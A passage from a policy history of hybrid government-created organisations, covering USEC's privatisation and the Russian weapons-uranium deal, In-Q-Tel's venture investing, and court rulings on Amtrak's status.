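The union went to court to get transcripts of the board's meetings, and Miller quoted them at length. Both outside bidders had told the directors that they would limit or postpone spending on AVLIS, the laser process on which USEC's business plan depended. One director, Christopher Coburn, pointed out that the board had been relying on a single source for its assumptions about a critical technology. The chairman, William Rainer, said it was impractical to bring in an independent expert at that stage and asked management for its opinion instead. Timbers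 defended AVLIS but admitted he was "very biased". J.P. Morgan, the board's financial adviser, which stood to receive a $7.5 million fee if the sale went through, also dismissed the bidders' doubts.

Miller's union feared for its members' jobs and opposed the sale, but the transcripts support his main complaint, that the board settled a technical question by asking people who would profit from one answer. Rainer had signed a waiver of the conflict-of-interest law for Timbers, and the Justice Department told the union that the waiver made a prosecution hopeless. USEC spent more than $100 million on AVLIS after the sale and abandoned it in June 1999, less than a year later.

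### The agent for Russia's weapons uranium

In February 1993 Russia agreed to sell the United States, over twenty years, 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from dismantled weapons, enough for about 20,000 warheads. Russia would dilute it to reactor grade before shipping it. The two governments expected Russia to earn about $12 billion, some $8 billion for the enrichment and $4 billion for the natural uranium. The money would go to the places where Russia had made its weapons, reducing the risk that their staff or materials would end up with hostile states or terrorists.

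The United States made USEC its only agent for buying the Russian fuel. Like COMSAT in INTELSAT, USEC represented the country while running its own business. But the Russian fuel replaced fuel that USEC could have made. According to Miller's figures from 2000, the Russian enrichment cost USEC $88 a unit, including shipping. New customers paid $80 to $85, while customers on some old contracts still paid $125.

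The Russian fuel cost less than USEC's own production, which averaged more than $95 a unit. But that average included fixed costs, which USEC had to pay however much it produced. Making one more unit cost only about $60, except in the four summer months, when electricity was expensive.

| Price the customer paid | Gain on a Russian unit | Gain on one more home-made unit |
|---|---|---|
| $82 (a new contract) | −$6 | $22 |
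| $125 (the best old contracts) | $37 | $65 |

Whatever the customer paid, USEC did $28 better by making the unit itself. The agreement called for 5.5 million units a year:

$28 × 5.5 million = $154 million a year

If USEC could have saved this money only in the eight cheaper months, the sum would fall to about $103 million. That is close to USEC's own figure for the cost to its shareholders, which Miller reports as $100 million a year.

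Thomas Neff, the MIT physicist who first proposed the agreement, estimated in the Arms Control Association's *Privatizing U.S. National Security* that USEC's profits would roughly triple if the agreement collapsed, partly because uranium prices would rise without the Russian supply.

USEC had put its business first even under government ownership. Neff writes that at a meeting in Moscow in July 1996, Russia offered to deliver 18 tonnes of weapons uranium in 1997 instead of 10. USEC said it could take only 12. It then asked American officials to approve 12 tonnes without telling them about the larger offer. Once the offer came to light, the two sides amended the contract to 18 tonnes.

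USEC's defenders argued in the Arms Control Association's *A Response to Thomas Neff’s ‘Decision Time for the HEU Deal’* that the company's interests supported the agreement. USEC was the only American producer, and it had enough customers to absorb the Russian fuel and stocks to cover any interruption. These were good reasons to involve USEC, but they also explain why it wanted to remain the agent, since another agent could have sold the same fuel in competition with it. USEC therefore gained most by controlling the Russian supply while buying as little of it as possible at the lowest price it could get.

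### Stiglitz's objections and the government's answer

The economist Joseph Stiglitz served on President Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers from 1993 to 1997 and chaired it for part of that time. He generally favoured privatisation but opposed this sale, and the council delayed it while he was chairman. At the hearing in 2000, he said most questions he had faced in government were hard to judge, but this one had large risks and "virtually no upside gains".

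His main objection was that a private USEC would have a strong incentive to slow the flow of Russian uranium. He doubted that regulators could prevent this, or that the threat of losing its role as agent would deter the company. He said that USEC's representatives had assured a White House meeting that they would always put the national interest first. They did not realise that some people at the meeting already knew about the secret arrangement to decline Russia's larger offer.

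Stiglitz also found few benefits in selling USEC. Turning the enrichment programme into a government corporation had already made it more efficient. Competition could not be relied on to make it much more efficient, because USEC had few rivals and governments owned large parts of them. The sale would help balance the budget for one year, but the government would lose USEC's later profits. Part of the price was for uranium that the government could have sold without selling the company.

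Gensler replied that Congress had ordered the sale in two laws and that the Treasury had followed them closely, after consulting more than a dozen agencies. The National Security Council had found the plan consistent with national security. Under Secretary of Energy Ernest Moniz accepted that a private agent's interests would sometimes conflict with the government's. He called this "a perpetual tension to be managed" and said the government could replace USEC if necessary. Both men pointed out that the market had worsened since 1998.

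Congress had ordered the sale, but only on certain conditions, and the agencies did not check rigorously whether the sale met them. The Commerce Department warned that judging this would take "great speculation" about future markets and politics. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had to consider whether USEC would remain a reliable supplier, relied on its credit rating. Moniz's answer also assumed that the government was ready to replace its agent. In May 1998 Clinton had issued an order, which appears in the U.S. Code (2014), setting up an Enrichment Oversight Committee to supervise the agreement. GAO found in 2000 that the committee kept no minutes and had never drawn up the required procedures for choosing another agent.

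### The deliveries of 1998 and 1999

Russia interrupted its deliveries for much of 1997, and again from late 1998 until early 1999, in a dispute over the natural uranium in the fuel. USEC paid only for the enrichment, and under the 1996 Act Russia got back an equivalent amount of natural uranium to sell. American and European trade limits made those sales difficult, and prices were falling.

The sale of USEC made matters worse. In June 1998 Russia had a draft agreement to sell its uranium to three Western companies. Later that month USEC's prospectus showed the company planned to sell more than 60 million pounds of uranium by July 2005, most of which the Energy Department had given it. The three companies told Russia they would have to revise their offer. On 2 September President Yeltsin told Clinton he was about to announce the end of the whole agreement, and Clinton talked him out of it.

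In October Congress provided $325 million to buy the natural uranium from the 1997 and 1998 deliveries. That was about a sixth of what the government had just earned by selling USEC. The Energy Department agreed to keep this uranium, and 30 million pounds of its own, off the market for ten years. Deliveries resumed after the two countries signed an agreement in March 1999.

USEC caused the next crisis itself in the autumn of 1999, when it considered resigning as agent unless the government paid it $200 million over two years. It was still making money on the Russian fuel, because its old contracts paid well, but less than it had expected. The Energy Secretary replied that the company's figures did not justify the request and that it might not need any money. USEC dropped its threat on 1 December without getting the money, saying that resigning would cost it more in the long run.

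By the end of 1999 Russia had diluted about 75 tonnes of weapons uranium, short of the 94 the contract called for. USEC was not to blame for the whole shortfall. The first interruption came before the government sold USEC, Russia refused to sell its natural uranium below a minimum price, and faulty shipping cylinders caused another delay. USEC also paid Russia on time throughout. Russia completed the deliveries in 2013, and Columbia Climate School's *Fletcher Newton Oral History* (2026) records that the agreement removed the full 500 tonnes. Stiglitz had been right about USEC's incentives, but the government kept the agreement going with public money and repeated intervention.

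### Closing the plants

Just before the sale, USEC promised the Treasury that it would keep both plants open until January 2005. The promise would lapse if certain events threatened the company, including a fall in its credit rating below investment grade. On 3 February 2000, USEC forecast much lower earnings, halved its dividend, and announced 850 job cuts and a plan to buy back its own shares. Standard & Poor's lowered its rating below investment grade the next day.

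Miller accused USEC of buying back shares to get out of its promise. An analyst at Morgan Stanley, which had led the share offering, had noted that aggressive buybacks could lower the rating and so let the company close a plant. Timbers denied any manipulation and said the earnings forecast would have mattered most to the rating agencies. His explanation is plausible, since the forecast was very bad. But the Treasury had accepted a promise that USEC could escape through its own financial decisions.

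The NRC reviewed whether USEC could still provide a reliable domestic supply. It decided not to revoke the company's certificate to run the plants, because revoking it would have harmed that supply. USEC stopped enriching uranium at Portsmouth in 2001. The Energy Department had announced that it would spend $630 million on measures that included keeping the plant ready to restart.

After AVLIS ended, USEC turned to centrifuges. In 2002 it agreed with the Energy Department to develop a design that the department had abandoned in 1985 in favour of lasers. It applied for a $2 billion federal loan guarantee in 2008 but never received it, though the department later paid for more testing. The government remained financially involved with the company after the sale, and GAO later examined exchanges of money, uranium and services between the department and the company up to July 2015.

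USEC stopped enriching uranium at Paducah in 2013, the year the Russian deliveries ended. In March 2014 it filed for bankruptcy, with $530 million of debt due that October. Its lenders exchanged that debt for a smaller debt and most of the shares, and the company became Centrus Energy in September.

### Why USEC failed

USEC had been in trouble for more than a decade before the Fukushima accident of March 2011. Its gross profit had fallen to $233.6 million by the 2000 fiscal year, less than half of the 1995 figure. By January 2001 its shares were worth $4.37, according to Government Executive (2001). The accident probably determined when the company went bankrupt, because Japan shut down its reactors, Germany closed eight of its own, and the price of enrichment fell just as USEC needed money for its centrifuges.

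Old technology explains more of the decline. USEC's plants were nearly 50 years old and used enormous amounts of electricity, while its competitors used centrifuges. The government was partly responsible, because it had dropped its own centrifuge programme and then relied on a laser process that did not work commercially when it sold USEC. Urenco, a European rival, opened a centrifuge plant in New Mexico in 2010, so the American market could support new enrichment capacity from a company with competitive technology.

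The terms of the sale made it harder for USEC to catch up. The company had to keep two plants open even though the Russian fuel left it with enough work for about one. In early 2000 the plants were running at only 25 to 35 per cent of capacity. Congress wanted a viable company, but the terms did not require USEC to save its early profits for a new plant. Miller calculated that USEC had borrowed $200 million since the sale, largely to buy back shares and pay dividends larger than its earnings.

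Government ownership would have let the government keep the profits in the business and order USEC to buy Russian fuel at a loss, but it would not have made the old plants competitive. Neff thought the original government corporation had been a reasonable idea and suggested creating another for the Russian agreement. But USEC had concealed Russia's larger offer while it was still government-owned, so a new corporation would also have needed officials who knew what it was doing.

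### Centrus in 2026

Centrus is much smaller than USEC was. Its 2025 revenue of $449 million was less than a third of USEC's in 2000. In the third quarter of 2026 it earned $31.6 million on revenue of $55.5 million, according to Centrus Energy's *Centrus Reports Third Quarter 2026 Results* (2026).

The federal government has again become one of Centrus's most important customers. In 2019 the Energy Department hired the company to build sixteen centrifuges at Piketon, Ohio, the site of the old Portsmouth plant. They make fuel with up to 20 per cent uranium-235, which many new reactor designs need. On 1 July 2026 Centrus announced that it had signed another contract, competitively awarded and worth $900 million (Centrus Energy's *Centrus Signs Contract with Department of Energy for $900 Million Award* (2026)). Patel's *Centrus Signs $900M DOE Contract* (2026) reports that the company will now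 switch the Piketon machines, the only ones in the country making this fuel, to commercial production. In October its Tennessee factory shipped the first new centrifuge for a multibillion-dollar expansion of the site, according to World Nuclear News' *Centrus ships first centrifuge for Piketon plant expansion* (2026).

Policy towards Russian uranium has reversed since the 1990s. Congress banned imports of Russian reactor fuel in 2024, with temporary exceptions for buyers who have no other source. The Energy Department no longer relies on a single company. In January 2026 it divided $2.7 billion equally among Centrus, the American start-up General Matter and the French company Orano. Centrus and General Matter are to produce the more highly enriched fuel, and Orano is to produce the ordinary kind. The government has fewer choices for military work, because its nonproliferation commitments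 favour American uranium and enrichment for the reactors that make tritium for its weapons.

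## In-Q-Tel and government-created venture investors, 1999 to today

In-Q-Tel, now called IQT, is a nonprofit company that invests in start-ups whose technology might help American intelligence agencies. It began in 1999 at the request of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), which funds it by contract. Congress wrote the powers of COMSAT and USEC into law, but In-Q-Tel has no congressional charter. It is a non-stock corporation under Delaware law, so it has no shareholders.

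The CIA had developed the U-2 spy plane and the Corona satellites, but by 1998 its leaders thought that commercial companies had overtaken it in information technology. Many start-ups would not work for the government. Yannuzzi, who belonged to the CIA team that planned In-Q-Tel, explained in *In-Q-Tel* (2000) that complying with federal purchasing rules often cost small companies too much.

The Government Corporation Control Act restricts new federal corporations, which may be one reason the CIA asked a private group led by Norman Augustine, a former head of Lockheed Martin, to found In-Q-Tel. Congress provided start-up money.

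The CIA and In-Q-Tel signed a five-year "Charter Agreement", which is a contract despite its name, and a funding contract that they could renew each year. In-Q-Tel chooses its own investments and does not need the CIA's approval for a deal. The agency can end the relationship by not renewing the contract, whereas closing the Synthetic Fuels Corporation took an Act of Congress.

### From a problem to a product

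Before In-Q-Tel could look for technology, the CIA had to explain what it needed. The In-Q-Tel Interface Center, a small office inside the agency, consulted the CIA's 80 or more offices and interviewed about 100 specialists. It collected some 500 suggestions and cut them to between 30 and 40, then to a final "problem set" that left out anything classified. This was apparently the first such list for the whole agency, according to Business Executives for National Security's *Accelerating the Acquisition and Implementation of New Technologies for Intelligence* (2001). In-Q-Tel concentrated on problems that private customers shared, because companies and investors would then have their own reasons to work on them.

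In-Q-Tel looks into about 1,000 companies a year, according to German (2025), in *Meet the CIA-backed venture fund behind Palantir, Anduril*. Its technical staff examine the promising ones closely, and one chief executive recalled specialists questioning him for two or three months. In-Q-Tel then offers one of two kinds of deal, which IQT's *our history* describes:

- A technology development agreement is typically worth $500,000 to $3 million. In-Q-Tel pays the company to adapt its product for government users and also receives a small stake, usually a warrant, which is a right to buy shares later at a set price.
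- An equity-only investment is typically worth $250,000 to $500,000. It lets In-Q-Tel follow a new technology and perhaps pay for development later.

Either deal allows In-Q-Tel to send an observer to the company's board. The company keeps ownership of its inventions, while the government normally gets a permanent free licence to use those it has paid for. The CIA can accept narrower rights if a company would otherwise refuse.

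In-Q-Tel says that commercial funds usually invest about $40 for each dollar it invests, which would make its share about 2.4 per cent. The ratio does not measure how much money In-Q-Tel attracted, since some of those funds would have invested anyway. But investors do seem to value its vetting. Paul Kwan of General Catalyst, a large venture fund that has invested alongside In-Q-Tel, called the process "a giant proctology exam" that was worth it for the stamp of approval.

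One of the CIA's original problems was how to combine maps with other kinds of data. In 2003 In-Q-Tel invested in Keyhole, a company that wanted to build a mapping tool for the Pentagon's National Imagery and Mapping Agency. In-Q-Tel says that within weeks the agency was using Keyhole's technology to support American troops in Iraq. Google then bought Keyhole and in 2005 released a commercial version, Google Earth. The government got its tool quickly, and a much richer company then paid to improve it. But a small investor such as In-Q-Tel could not have chosen Keyhole's buyer or decided what the buyer did with the technology.

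In-Q-Tel has no shareholders, so its profits do not go to private owners. Under its original agreement with the CIA, half of the net gain from an investment pays for more In-Q-Tel projects. The other half pays for technology projects that the CIA chooses, giving priority to its own needs and then to those of other intelligence agencies.

### The review of 2001

Soon after In-Q-Tel started, Congress ordered an independent review of its costs and benefits. The CIA asked Business Executives for National Security, a nonprofit group of business leaders, to conduct the review, and the group assembled a panel of thirty private-sector executives, who reported in June 2001. It was the fourth review in two years, according to Government Executive's *CIA startup technology firm gets cautious thumbs-up* (2001). Several members were sceptical at first and asked why the government should fund a company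 that would compete with private investors. The panel's verdict was favourable, and it is more convincing because some of these members' firms could have seen In-Q-Tel as a rival.

The panel concluded that In-Q-Tel was worth the risk. In-Q-Tel had considered more than 750 proposals and signed contracts with 23 companies, many of which had never worked for the government. The CIA could use or try five technologies or services, and three pilots had begun. One product was an electronic system for briefing the president-elect during the transition.

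As of March 2001, In-Q-Tel was still doing very little investing in the usual sense. The CIA had committed $62.7 million to it, but only $2.6 million had gone into shares. About $30.1 million had paid for developing and testing technology, and $10.1 million for overheads.

The panel found the biggest problems inside the CIA. Up to six boards might have to approve a new product before it could be added to the agency's computer systems. The Interface Center spent more time overseeing In-Q-Tel than introducing it to possible users, and the CIA's analysts learned more about In-Q-Tel from the news than from their own agency. In-Q-Tel's reputation therefore depended on a process it did not control. The panel told the CIA to simplify that process and put more senior people in the Interface Center. It also recommended against further special reviews until the first agreement expired in July 2004.

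Another recommendation was that In-Q-Tel should serve only the CIA until it had succeeded there, but it expanded sooner than this implied. Its own timeline, in Rubinson (2026), *Public-private Partnership Mission Investing In Medical Technology*, shows that the mapping agency joined in 2001 and the FBI in 2004. In-Q-Tel now works with more than a dozen American agencies and with the British and Australian intelligence services.

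### Money and results

ProPublica's *In Q Tel Inc* collects the company's tax filings. "Contributions" in these filings are mainly government funding.

| Year to March | Contributions ($ million) | Total income ($ million) | Expenses ($ million) | Total assets ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 56.5 | 57.8 | 46.2 | 178.0 |
| 2016 | 91.4 | 112.8 | 74.5 | 472.5 |
| 2021 | 115.9 | 324.4 | 107.1 | 928.1 |
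| 2024 | 103.3 | 108.3 | 141.6 | 997.5 |

In-Q-Tel's income in 2021 included $202 million listed under "program services" in its filing. Most of this was probably profit on investments, because the same line showed a loss of $9 million in 2024, which would be odd for ordinary fees. GiveRadar's *In-Q-Tel Inc* reports total income of $132.1 million for the year to March 2025, and Grantable's *In-Q-TEL Inc* reports total assets of $980.6 million.

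The CIA had hoped that In-Q-Tel would eventually need less public money, but contributions made up 73 per cent of its income from 2011 to 2024 ($1.34 billion of $1.84 billion). By March 2024 it had also built up net assets of $895 million, enough to cover more than six years of expenses at that year's rate.

The 2001 panel had foreseen that as such wealth made In-Q-Tel less dependent on annual funding, the CIA would have to rely more on the terms of their contract to control it. Annual funding still matters, partly because shares in start-ups can be hard to sell. Steve Bowsher, the chief executive, told German in 2025 that he worried someone in the Trump administration who did not understand In-Q-Tel's work might cut its funding.

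By 23 April 2026 In-Q-Tel had made more than 850 investments, about 15 per cent of them in start-ups based abroad. More than 50 of the companies are now worth over $1 billion, according to IQT's *investing in global innovation to secure the nation*. In 2025 the firm had invested in 32 of the companies on a list of the 100 fastest-growing venture-backed defence start-ups, far more than any other fund.

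These figures show that In-Q-Tel is good at finding companies that grow, but Bowsher says its main goal is "pilots and adoptions", meaning that government users test a product and then adopt it permanently. Outsiders cannot check how often this happens, because agencies keep many of their purchases secret. Even with inside access, the 2001 panel had trouble assessing In-Q-Tel's results. In-Q-Tel had tried two sets of measures in two years, and Congress, the CIA and the company all judged success differently.

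Two of In-Q-Tel's investments suggest that access to government users was worth at least as much to the companies as the money. Bounce Imaging makes a ball covered in cameras that soldiers can throw into a room before they enter it. When In-Q-Tel invested in 2018, the company had annual sales of about $1 million, mostly to police forces. In 2025 it expected sales of $15 million and credited In-Q-Tel with helping it win defence work. Altaeros makes an uncrewed communications blimp, which tore apart during a demonstration. The government customer suggested buying stronger fabric from one of the military's suppliers, and that worked. But In-Q-Tel and its companies were happy to talk about these cases, so they are weak evidence of how often its investments fail.

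### Conflicts, pay and secrecy

In-Q-Tel draws many of its trustees from the industries in which it invests, which makes conflicts of interest likely. The Wall Street Journal investigated trustees' interests in funded companies in 2016, and German writes that a few such ties have existed. Trustees without any stake in the industry would probably know less about it. But the CIA does not approve In-Q-Tel's investments, so protection against conflicts depends largely on the company's own rules about who may take part in a decision. The board is also close to the CIA. George Tenet, who ran the agency when it created In-Q-Tel, was still a paid trustee in the year to March 2024.

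The same year's filing lists almost $5 million in pay for Chris Darby, who stepped down as chief executive in September 2023. His successor, Bowsher, received $1.9 million plus $1.2 million in other compensation. Sue Gordon, the CIA officer who did most to get In-Q-Tel started, responded to criticism of the chief executive's pay by saying that the head of Northrop Grumman earns far more. The comparison is weak because Northrop Grumman is a huge defence contractor and In-Q-Tel has fewer than 200 employees. The 2001 panel's comparison with financial firms is better because they compete with In-Q-Tel for the same people. The panel found In-Q-Tel's pay high for the public sector but reasonable for the private sector. However, In-Q-Tel receives about $100 million a year from taxpayers, whereas private fund managers have to persuade investors to give them money.

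Yannuzzi wrote in 2000 that In-Q-Tel would at first do only unclassified work and would be open about its link to the CIA. The link is still public, but some of In-Q-Tel's investments are secret. It also refuses to disclose how much it has invested in total. German estimates the total at $1.8 billion or more. Revealing which products spies use could help an enemy, but it is harder to see how revealing a 25-year total could.

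### The imitators

Other agencies soon followed the CIA into venture investing. Carlson (2006), in *Govt Agencies Aim Capital at Private Sector*, reported that several were doing so much more quietly, a trend that critics called risky. The Army's fund, OnPoint Technologies, specialised in portable power for soldiers. NASA launched Red Planet Capital in 2006, but the administration ended its funding the following year. That was too soon to judge the fund, since venture investments often lose money early and investors usually wait about five years before deciding whether a fund has succeeded. In-Q-Tel had the advantage of a five-year agreement and continued funding from its sponsor.

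The Defense Department's Office of Strategic Capital, created in 2022, mainly makes loans. A loan can be much larger than an In-Q-Tel investment, and if a company fails, lenders have a claim on its assets before shareholders do. But the government gains nothing extra if the borrower becomes very valuable, and it can lose heavily if the borrower fails, as it did after guaranteeing the Great Plains loan. The office became an In-Q-Tel partner in 2023. Glassman (2026) lists it among six organisations under the Pentagon's chief technology officer.

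### AI and the limits of a small stake

In-Q-Tel was an early investor in Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to the armed forces and intelligence agencies, and in Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons. By 2026 its fields included "AI enablement", robotics and other "physical AI", and autonomy. In October 2026 the Pentagon announced an agreement with In-Q-Tel and the CIA (*Pentagon's Critical Technologies Office Partners With In-Q-Tel to Speed Tech to Warfighters*, 2026). In-Q-Tel will look for and assess commercial technology in six areas, including applied AI, and the Pentagon will find military users for it. The aim is to have prototypes in field trials within twelve months.

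The German drone maker Quantum Systems is an example of how a small investment can bring influence. Its co-chief executive, Sven Kruck, said In-Q-Tel and other American investors had helped it win work with the CIA and the FBI (O'Donnell and Rugamer, 2026, *Exclusive-CIA-backed investor helped top German drones firm break into US*). The contracts were modest, but they gave the company credibility. Marie-Agnes Strack-Zimmermann, who chairs the European Parliament's defence committee, warned that In-Q-Tel could gain strategic influence through its stakes, observer rights, development deals and access to government contracts. Kruck, however, said In-Q-Tel had not sent him a "proactive email" in two years.

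Both could be right, because a company that hopes for American contracts may try to please In-Q-Tel without being asked. That influence depends on how much the company needs the American government as a customer. The shares give In-Q-Tel very little power. Quantum Systems is worth about $8 billion, so $3 million would buy less than 0.04 per cent of it. A holder of so few shares can learn about a company's plans and pay it to adapt a product, but cannot stop it from selling itself or releasing something dangerous. The same sum would buy even less of a leading frontier AI developer, which would also have many other customers.

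The American government has one firm power over Quantum Systems, which must get its approval before selling US-developed technology to other countries. That power comes from export law and would exist even if In-Q-Tel had never invested.

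## Who can hold a hybrid to account: courts, Congress and the President

Unlike export law, most public controls on a hybrid organisation depend on whether the law counts it as part of the government, and this varies from law to law. For example, Amtrak, the national passenger railway, counts as private when its workers want the Treasury to pay what Amtrak owes them, but as part of the government when it refuses a political advertisement.

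Congress created Amtrak in 1970 and declared that it would not be "an agency or establishment" of the government, the same phrase it had used for COMSAT. GAO advised in 1985 that the United States would not be liable for Amtrak's labour-protection obligations if Amtrak cut or ended its passenger service (GAO 1997). But the Freedom of Information Act applies to Amtrak in any year it receives a federal subsidy, and the Supreme Court has ruled that Amtrak is bound by the Constitution.

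Congress can also choose which individual controls apply to an organisation. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress calls the National Endowment for Democracy, which funds political and civic groups abroad, a private nonprofit. The endowment must still open its records under the Freedom of Information Act, and GAO may audit it. In 1997 Congress placed the National Academy of Sciences, a private organisation with a federal charter, under part of the law on government advisory committees.

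The table compares five controls on the hybrids in this history and on Amtrak. Its last column applies a test the Supreme Court set in 1995. Amtrak is the only one of these bodies the Court has ruled on.

| Body | Open records | Audit | Budget | Civil-service and ethics rules | Does the Constitution bind it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMSAT | Annual report to Congress; shareholders could inspect records | FCC set accounting rules | No appropriation; FCC approved borrowing | Board set pay; officers could take no outside salary | Probably not |
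| Synthetic Fuels Corporation | Board met in public, with exceptions | Inspector general; GAO reviews | Treasury money, which Congress could cut | No federal employment law; directors disclosed their finances | Probably |
| USEC before its sale | Freedom of Information Act | Yearly audit under the 1945 Act | Yearly budget to the President and Congress | Federal conflict-of-interest law, with waivers | Probably |
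| USEC after its sale | Only what listed companies must disclose | Private auditor | Its own | Those of a private company | Probably not |
| In-Q-Tel | Public tax filings | Terms of its CIA contract; special reviews | Yearly funding through the CIA | Its own conflict rules | Probably not |
| Amtrak | Freedom of Information Act in subsidised years | Inspector general | Congress and the President in effect set it | Congress limits directors' pay | Yes |

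Public money brought many of these controls. Amtrak, which received more than $41 billion in public funds in its first 43 years, faces most of them. COMSAT received no appropriations and answered mainly to the FCC. In-Q-Tel is an exception because it relies largely on public money but has no charter and deals with the CIA by contract. USEC is the most troubling case because nearly all these controls ended when the government sold it in 1998, yet it kept the public job of buying uranium from Russia's nuclear weapons.

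COMSAT's founding law contained a partial substitute for open records. District of Columbia company law let only shareholders with a certain percentage of a company's shares inspect and copy its records. Congress waived that minimum for COMSAT, so someone with a single $20 share had the same right of inspection as AT&T. This helped investors more than the public, since a person had to become a shareholder first.

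### Lebron and the billboard

Michael Lebron, who made billboard displays about public issues, signed a contract for a display space in Amtrak's Penn Station in New York. The legal scholar Chemerinsky, in *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corp. 513 U.S. 374 (1995)*, describes the display as a photomontage criticising the conservative politics of the Coors beer company. Amtrak rejected it for being political, and Lebron sued under the First Amendment, which protects speech from the government but not from private companies.

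The trial court ruled for Lebron because of Amtrak's close ties to the government. The appeals court reversed, noting that Congress had said Amtrak was not a government body. Lebron had told both courts that he was not making the simplest argument, that Amtrak was itself part of the government. The Supreme Court considered it anyway and accepted it by eight votes to one.

The Supreme Court's *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995) held that a corporation is part of the government for First Amendment purposes if it meets three conditions:

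- the government created it by special law;
- it exists to further governmental objectives;
- the government keeps permanent authority to appoint a majority of its directors.

Under Justice Antonin Scalia's opinion, Congress's label for a corporation still has some legal effect. Congress can decide whether its own statutes, such as the one governing how agencies make rules, apply to the corporation, and it can take away the government's usual immunity from lawsuits. But it cannot decide what constitutional rights citizens have against the corporation. Otherwise, Scalia reasoned, the government could escape its most serious obligations just by forming a company. He also pointed out that Congress had long treated such companies as part of the government, for example in the Government Corporation Control Act of 1945.

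The Court distinguished Amtrak from Conrail, a freight railway it had considered in 1974, because the government's control of Amtrak's board was "permanent". Government appointees held most of Conrail's board seats, but only while the government held or guaranteed at least half of the company's debt. The Court saw the government as a creditor at Conrail and as a policymaker at Amtrak. A company therefore might not become a government body if the government takes over its board temporarily to protect a loan.

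Lebron still did not get his billboard. The Constitution required Amtrak to justify its refusal as a government body would, but when the case went back to the appeals court, the court held that Amtrak could reasonably keep political advertising out of that space.

### Applying the test to COMSAT

COMSAT meets the first two conditions and clearly fails the third.

| Condition | Amtrak | COMSAT |
|---|---|---|
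| Created by special law | Yes, in 1970 | Yes, under the 1962 Act |
| Governmental objectives | Yes, to save passenger trains | Yes, including foreign policy and service to poor countries |
| Government permanently appoints most directors | Yes, eight of nine by 2015 | No, three of fifteen |
| Result | Part of the government | Private |

The President would have needed to appoint eight of COMSAT's directors. He appointed the whole board at first, since the incorporators served as directors until the shareholders' first meeting in 1964. But that power was temporary, so it would not have changed the result.

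Chemerinsky nevertheless lists COMSAT among the corporations that *Lebron* brings under the Constitution, along with the Corporation for Public Broadcasting and two others. The test he quotes does not fit COMSAT, though it fits the Corporation for Public Broadcasting because the President appoints its directors.

A court might still have held the government responsible for a specific act by COMSAT, such as a vote in INTELSAT that officials had ordered. But COMSAT's ordinary business decisions were private, so the First Amendment would not have stopped it from refusing a customer because of a political message. Its duty as a common carrier to serve everyone on equal terms probably would have. COMSAT also had immunity from antitrust suits for its official role in INTELSAT, so it could share one of the government's protections without having the government's constitutional duties.

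### The railway that helped write its rivals' rules

Amtrak runs most of its trains on tracks that freight railways own. By law its trains have priority, but freight traffic often delayed them. In 2008 Congress told Amtrak and the Federal Railroad Administration, a government agency, to write performance standards together. The standards, finished in May 2010, required trains to be on time 80 to 95 per cent of the time, depending on the route and year, and allowed the freight railways to cause no more than 900 minutes of delay per 10,000 train-miles. Amtrak's own conductors decided who had caused each delay.

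If a train's on-time rate was below 80 per cent for two quarters in a row, a federal board could investigate. If the board found that a freight railway had failed to give Amtrak priority, it could order the railway to pay Amtrak damages. Amtrak was therefore helping to write rules that could bring it money.

The freight railways sued, arguing that Congress could not give a private company the power to regulate others. The appeals court in Washington agreed. It accepted Congress's description of Amtrak as a private, profit-making corporation and struck down the standards.

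In March 2015 the Supreme Court unanimously set that decision aside in *Department of Transportation v. Association of American Railroads*. The Court considered who controlled Amtrak rather than how it was labeled. The Transportation Secretary held most of Amtrak's common stock and all of its preferred stock, and had a seat on the board. The President appointed seven of the other eight directors. Congress required Amtrak to keep a route between Louisiana and Florida, offer cheaper fares to elderly and disabled passengers, and buy American materials for large orders. The Court concluded that Amtrak had acted as part of the government when it wrote the standards.

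That answered the freight railways' first objection but raised others. Justice Samuel Alito, who agreed with the result, wrote separately that if Amtrak was the government, its leaders had to meet the Constitution's requirements for public officers, including an oath and a commission. The freight railways had said that Amtrak's directors took no oath, and the government's lawyers did not reply. Alito also objected to a clause that let an arbitrator settle disagreements between Amtrak and the agency. He argued that a private arbitrator could not make binding rules for an industry, and that a public one who answered to nobody would have to be appointed by the President and confirmed by the Senate.

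The appeals court ruled against the scheme again in 2016, partly because it let a company with a financial interest regulate its competitors. In 2018 the court removed the arbitration clause and let the rest stand, because the agency could now reject any standard.

These rulings limit the powers Congress can give a company like COMSAT. Such a company can own satellites, sign contracts and vote as the government tells it to, but it cannot write binding rules for its competitors while private shareholders elect most of its directors. To give a corporation that power, Congress must make it governmental and accept the rules on appointing officers, and even then the corporation's own business interests may be an obstacle.

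### Public law or results?

According to the Congressional Research Service report *The Quasi Government*, critics of hybrids argue that organizations exercising public power must be governed by public law, while supporters argue that results justify flexible organizational forms.

Scholars in the public-law school want a clear line of authority from the voters to the President, and from the President to each official. A commission under former President Hoover gave the classic version of this view in 1949, when it complained of barriers that made many bureaus partly independent of the President. These scholars value political accountability above efficiency. In the early 1990s, for example, the tax service improved its collections, apparently at the expense of due process. That would count as a success if judged by revenue alone, but not to taxpayers who lost procedural protections.

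Alito gave this school's best argument in the 2015 case. "Liberty requires accountability", he wrote, warning that the government can regulate people without taking responsibility by presenting its own operation as an independent private concern. The people harmed may then have no official to vote out of office.

The results school replies that an agency can obey every purchasing rule and still serve the public badly by buying obsolete technology, as the CIA feared it was doing before it created In-Q-Tel. Gilman Louie, In-Q-Tel's first chief executive, said that Washington had been "a zero-defect culture for too long" and that government needed the freedom to fail. The Congressional Research Service itself found that the evidence then available pointed to better management in many agencies that had adopted businesslike methods.

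The results school's best example may be the Polish-American Enterprise Fund, which Congress authorised to invest in Polish companies after the fall of Communism. Private managers ran the fund, a Delaware nonprofit, and Congress let it spend its money "notwithstanding any other provision of law". In September 2001 it returned $120 million to the Treasury and gave $180 million to a new foundation for Poland. Some other enterprise funds did not have a good reputation, and news reports of alleged excesses led Congress and the executive branch to tighten their oversight.

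U.S. Investigations Services is a stronger example for the critics. In 1996 the government's personnel office moved about 700 staff who investigated applicants for security clearances into an employee-owned private company. The office gave the company a three-year noncompetitive contract and access to government databases. The company was worth $28.2 million in 1997. In January 2003 an investment firm reportedly paid $545 million for the employees' shares. Much of this increase came from new business, but the Congressional Research Service found it unclear which government assets the company had received. In 2014 the Justice Department accused the company of passing off hundreds of thousands of unfinished investigations as complete, and the company lost its government work.

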